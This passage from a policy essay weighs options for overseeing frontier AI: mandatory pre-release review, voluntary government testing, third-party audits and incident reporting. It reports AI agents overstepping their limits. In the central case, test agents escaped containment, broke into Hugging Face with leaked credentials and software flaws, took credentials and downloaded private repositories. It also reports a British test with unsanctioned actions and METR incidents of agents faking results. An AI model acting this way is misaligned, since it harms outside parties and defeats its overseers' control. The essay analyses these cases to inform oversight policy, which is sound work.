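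Testing can itself cause harm. In a British cyber test in July 2026, agents had live internet access to make their working conditions closer to a human attacker's. AISI found that they took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, and that some of these affected real people and organizations. OpenAI says that two of the actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another laboratory's models. The instructions named several systems as out of scope, but AISI thinks unclear wording may have contributed. A law that requires more testing would need to set security standards for testers, including government testers.

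Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies adjust their models and the software around them, and people find new uses. The American AI Security Act partly addresses this by requiring another review after a substantial modification, which means another wait. It would not cover the many small changes between reviews, which is why Nathan Calvin wants developers to keep monitoring after release.

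### The Hugging Face break-in

Helen Toner objected that many of the worst risks come from how companies use models internally, which a check before release doesn't cover. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test of that objection so far.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was measuring the hacking ability of two models, with some safeguards off, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The agents got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them pass the test, and broke in with leaked credentials and software flaws. Between July 11 and July 13 they ran commands on Hugging Face's production systems, took more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. A research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used, and that the company did not intend to release, did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller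 part.

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in.

| Date | Warning | What OpenAI did | Days before July 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through a flaw in a shared software server; around then a team saw them exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | No halt reported | 46 |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | 14 |
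| July 5 | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the server | Took the server offline, repaired it and resumed cyber tests on July 7 | 6 |

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The leaders handling incidents had not understood why the agents' messages to one another mattered. The company linked its models to the attack only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had announced a break-in by an unknown attacker.

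A review tied to release would have caught almost none of this. The American AI Security Act's requirement applies when a developer is about to release a model, and nobody planned to release the prototype. Reviewing GPT-5.6 would not have helped much either. Officials had previewed that model in June, and its customers got safeguards that the agents in the test lacked. Officials could have known exactly how well GPT-5.6 hacks without learning that OpenAI's test environment leaked.

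The SAFE AI Act draft comes closer, because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal deployment. But these agents escaped during training and testing, when evaluators would normally be measuring a model. Somebody would also have had to examine how well the laboratory contained its agents, who received the alarms and who could stop a test. OpenAI now accepts much of this for itself. Its *Path to Astra* says that a model with such strong cyber abilities needs safeguards during development as well as before deployment.

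This damages the case for bills that cover only release more than the general case for examining models before the public gets them. Hugging Face was harmed by one company's experiment. If OpenAI sold a model with the same behaviour and weak safeguards, thousands of customers could have the same accident. Two months later, AISI tested Astra, a model that was going on sale, for this kind of behaviour.

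The investigation afterwards shows that when a company sets the scope of an outside review, the review can miss important evidence. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that two researchers from METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They produced a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. That period excludes every warning in the table, so the public has mainly OpenAI's own account of why nobody stopped the tests.

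METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

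### What the substitutes offer

Critics and moderates have proposed three main alternatives to mandatory review. They differ in cost, in what they examine, and in who can act on the findings.

| Substitute | Cost to the developer | What it can detect | Who can act on it | Hugging Face warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing by CAISI | Staff time and early access; little delay if it runs alongside launch preparations | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | The developer; officials can warn likely targets | Missed, since the prototype was not for release |
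| Mandatory third-party audits | Auditors' fees, plus access to staff, records and models | Poor security and ignored alarms, as well as dangerous models | The company's leaders; regulators if the law gives them power | Likely caught by an auditor with continuous access, but probably not by a yearly visit |
| Disclosure and incident reports | Mostly paperwork and legal advice | What the company already knows and has to report | Regulators, whistleblowers, journalists and people who sue | Missed unless the law counts near misses |

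### Voluntary testing

In May 2026 Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, proposed that the government "kick the tires" of new models through CAISI. As Loesel summarizes it, developers would agree to share any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. Officials would use that time to identify threats and coordinate a response through existing channels, and Congress would not have to pass a law. The plan also doesn't depend on the executive branch having the authority to make vetting compulsory. *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball 2026), a podcast with the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, discusses why that authority is unclear.

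Much of the benefit of testing comes from early warning, which the government can give without the power to block a release. AISI found that recent open-weight models match the cyber performance of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. If CAISI learns that a new closed model can attack a common type of hospital software, hospitals have perhaps half a year to fix it before anyone can download a model with a similar ability. They have that time whether or not the government delays the closed model, provided its developer keeps criminals from using it.

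Compulsory review should therefore get credit only for what it adds to voluntary testing. In the earlier example, a 30-day wait cost society $3 billion and broke even by lowering the chance of a $500 billion disaster by 0.6 percentage points. Suppose voluntary tests with no wait would find the same dangers, and developers would fix four out of five of them. Compulsory review would then lower the chance of disaster by only a further 0.12 points, and the wait would break even only if the disaster would cost at least $2.5 trillion. If developers would fix just one in five, compulsory review would lower the chance by a further 0.48 points, and the break-even disaster cost would fall to $625 billion.

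Nobody knows the real fraction. Developers have strong reasons to fix flaws like the ones in ChatGPT Agent, which are easy to repair and would embarrass them. They have less reason to act on a finding that would mean shelving a model. A voluntary system is also weakest against the developers most likely to be careless, since they can decline to take part. And because it examines finished models, it too can miss dangers that arise earlier, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

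### Third-party audits

Ball also contributed to the audit plan from Brundage and colleagues. He and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, have supported making third-party audits mandatory. The FRONTIER Act would require them for large developers. These audits would look at a whole company, including how it uses models internally, protects them from theft and makes decisions about safety. An auditor reading OpenAI's incident records on July 6 would have had good reason to ask why cyber tests were about to resume.

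According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer doubts that private testers have enough capacity or the necessary security clearances. He is right about clearances when the tests involve weapons. To judge whether a model would help someone build a nuclear device, a tester has to know which steps are hard and which facts are secret, and the government can't share that knowledge widely.

The point is much weaker for agents that deceive their operators or escape. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a framework in October that uses both kinds of tester. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), an aide says that testing for biological and nuclear weapons risks might need national security expertise, while third-party testers might have expertise in deception and escape. Her plan would also require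 continuous testing, audits against federal standards and reports of safety incidents, but it leaves penalties to be decided later.

Private auditors and government reviewers both face a shortage of qualified people. The METR and Redwood analysis shows that private researchers can do difficult work quickly, but it involved only three people for six days, and auditing every large developer would take a whole profession. The government would have to hire its reviewers from the same small pool, so Gottheimer's objection also applies to his own bill.

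A worse weakness is that companies usually choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose financial ties, standardize contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm, and require a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for accounting firms in 2002. Private audits can work under supervision, but in accounting the need for it became clear only after the Enron scandal.

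Auditors cannot order a company to stop. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers only imminent catastrophes, and an agent copying files from another company would probably not qualify. A verifier could still conclude that the developer's precautions were inadequate. For failures like OpenAI's in May and June, that conclusion would have been more useful than an emergency power if the verifier had seen the records in time and the company had been required to respond.

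### Disclosure and incident reporting

Disclosure is the only substitute with a statutory record in the United States. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into commitments that the public can evaluate and the state can enforce. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* prefers disclosure to pre-approval because it lets legislators base rules on demonstrated risks. While experts have no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, the foundation argues, the reports will supply information for better laws. CSIS sees an emerging consensus across the states on published safety frameworks, which suggests that legislators find this duty the easiest to agree on.

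Critics of SB 53 think it relies too much on companies' honesty. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Governor Newsom, who signed the law, said it "does a little, not enough."

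The Carnegie study, published in November 2026, is more favourable but accepts part of this criticism. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma for legislators, who may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. A year after the law passed, however, the study says California still has basic needs to meet, which are to strengthen the network of people who can evaluate models, make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It calls the law a critical first step that should not be the last.

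Some of the study's contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in its subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Ball, who was on the advisory group, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. These ties are a reason to check the study's arguments, though people without them would also struggle to judge a reporting system in its first year.

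The Hugging Face case suggests extending SB 53's duty to report to near misses, such as agents escaping their test environment. The law was in force throughout, but that duty generally depends on actual harm, and the early warnings harmed nobody outside OpenAI. If it had covered near misses, California's 15-day deadline would have required a report on the events of May 26 by June 10, a month before the break-in. A report on the discovery of July 5 would have been due on July 20, a week too late. New York's 72-hour deadline would have moved that second report up to July 8, the day agents got out again.

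NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. A similar system for AI would add little burden for developers, because they already investigate such events, but it would depend on staff recognizing them. OpenAI's staff did not fully understand what they were seeing in June. The officials who received the report would also need enough expertise to understand its importance and some power to respond. SB 53 lets the state seek penalties for violations, but it doesn't let anyone order a laboratory to stop a test.
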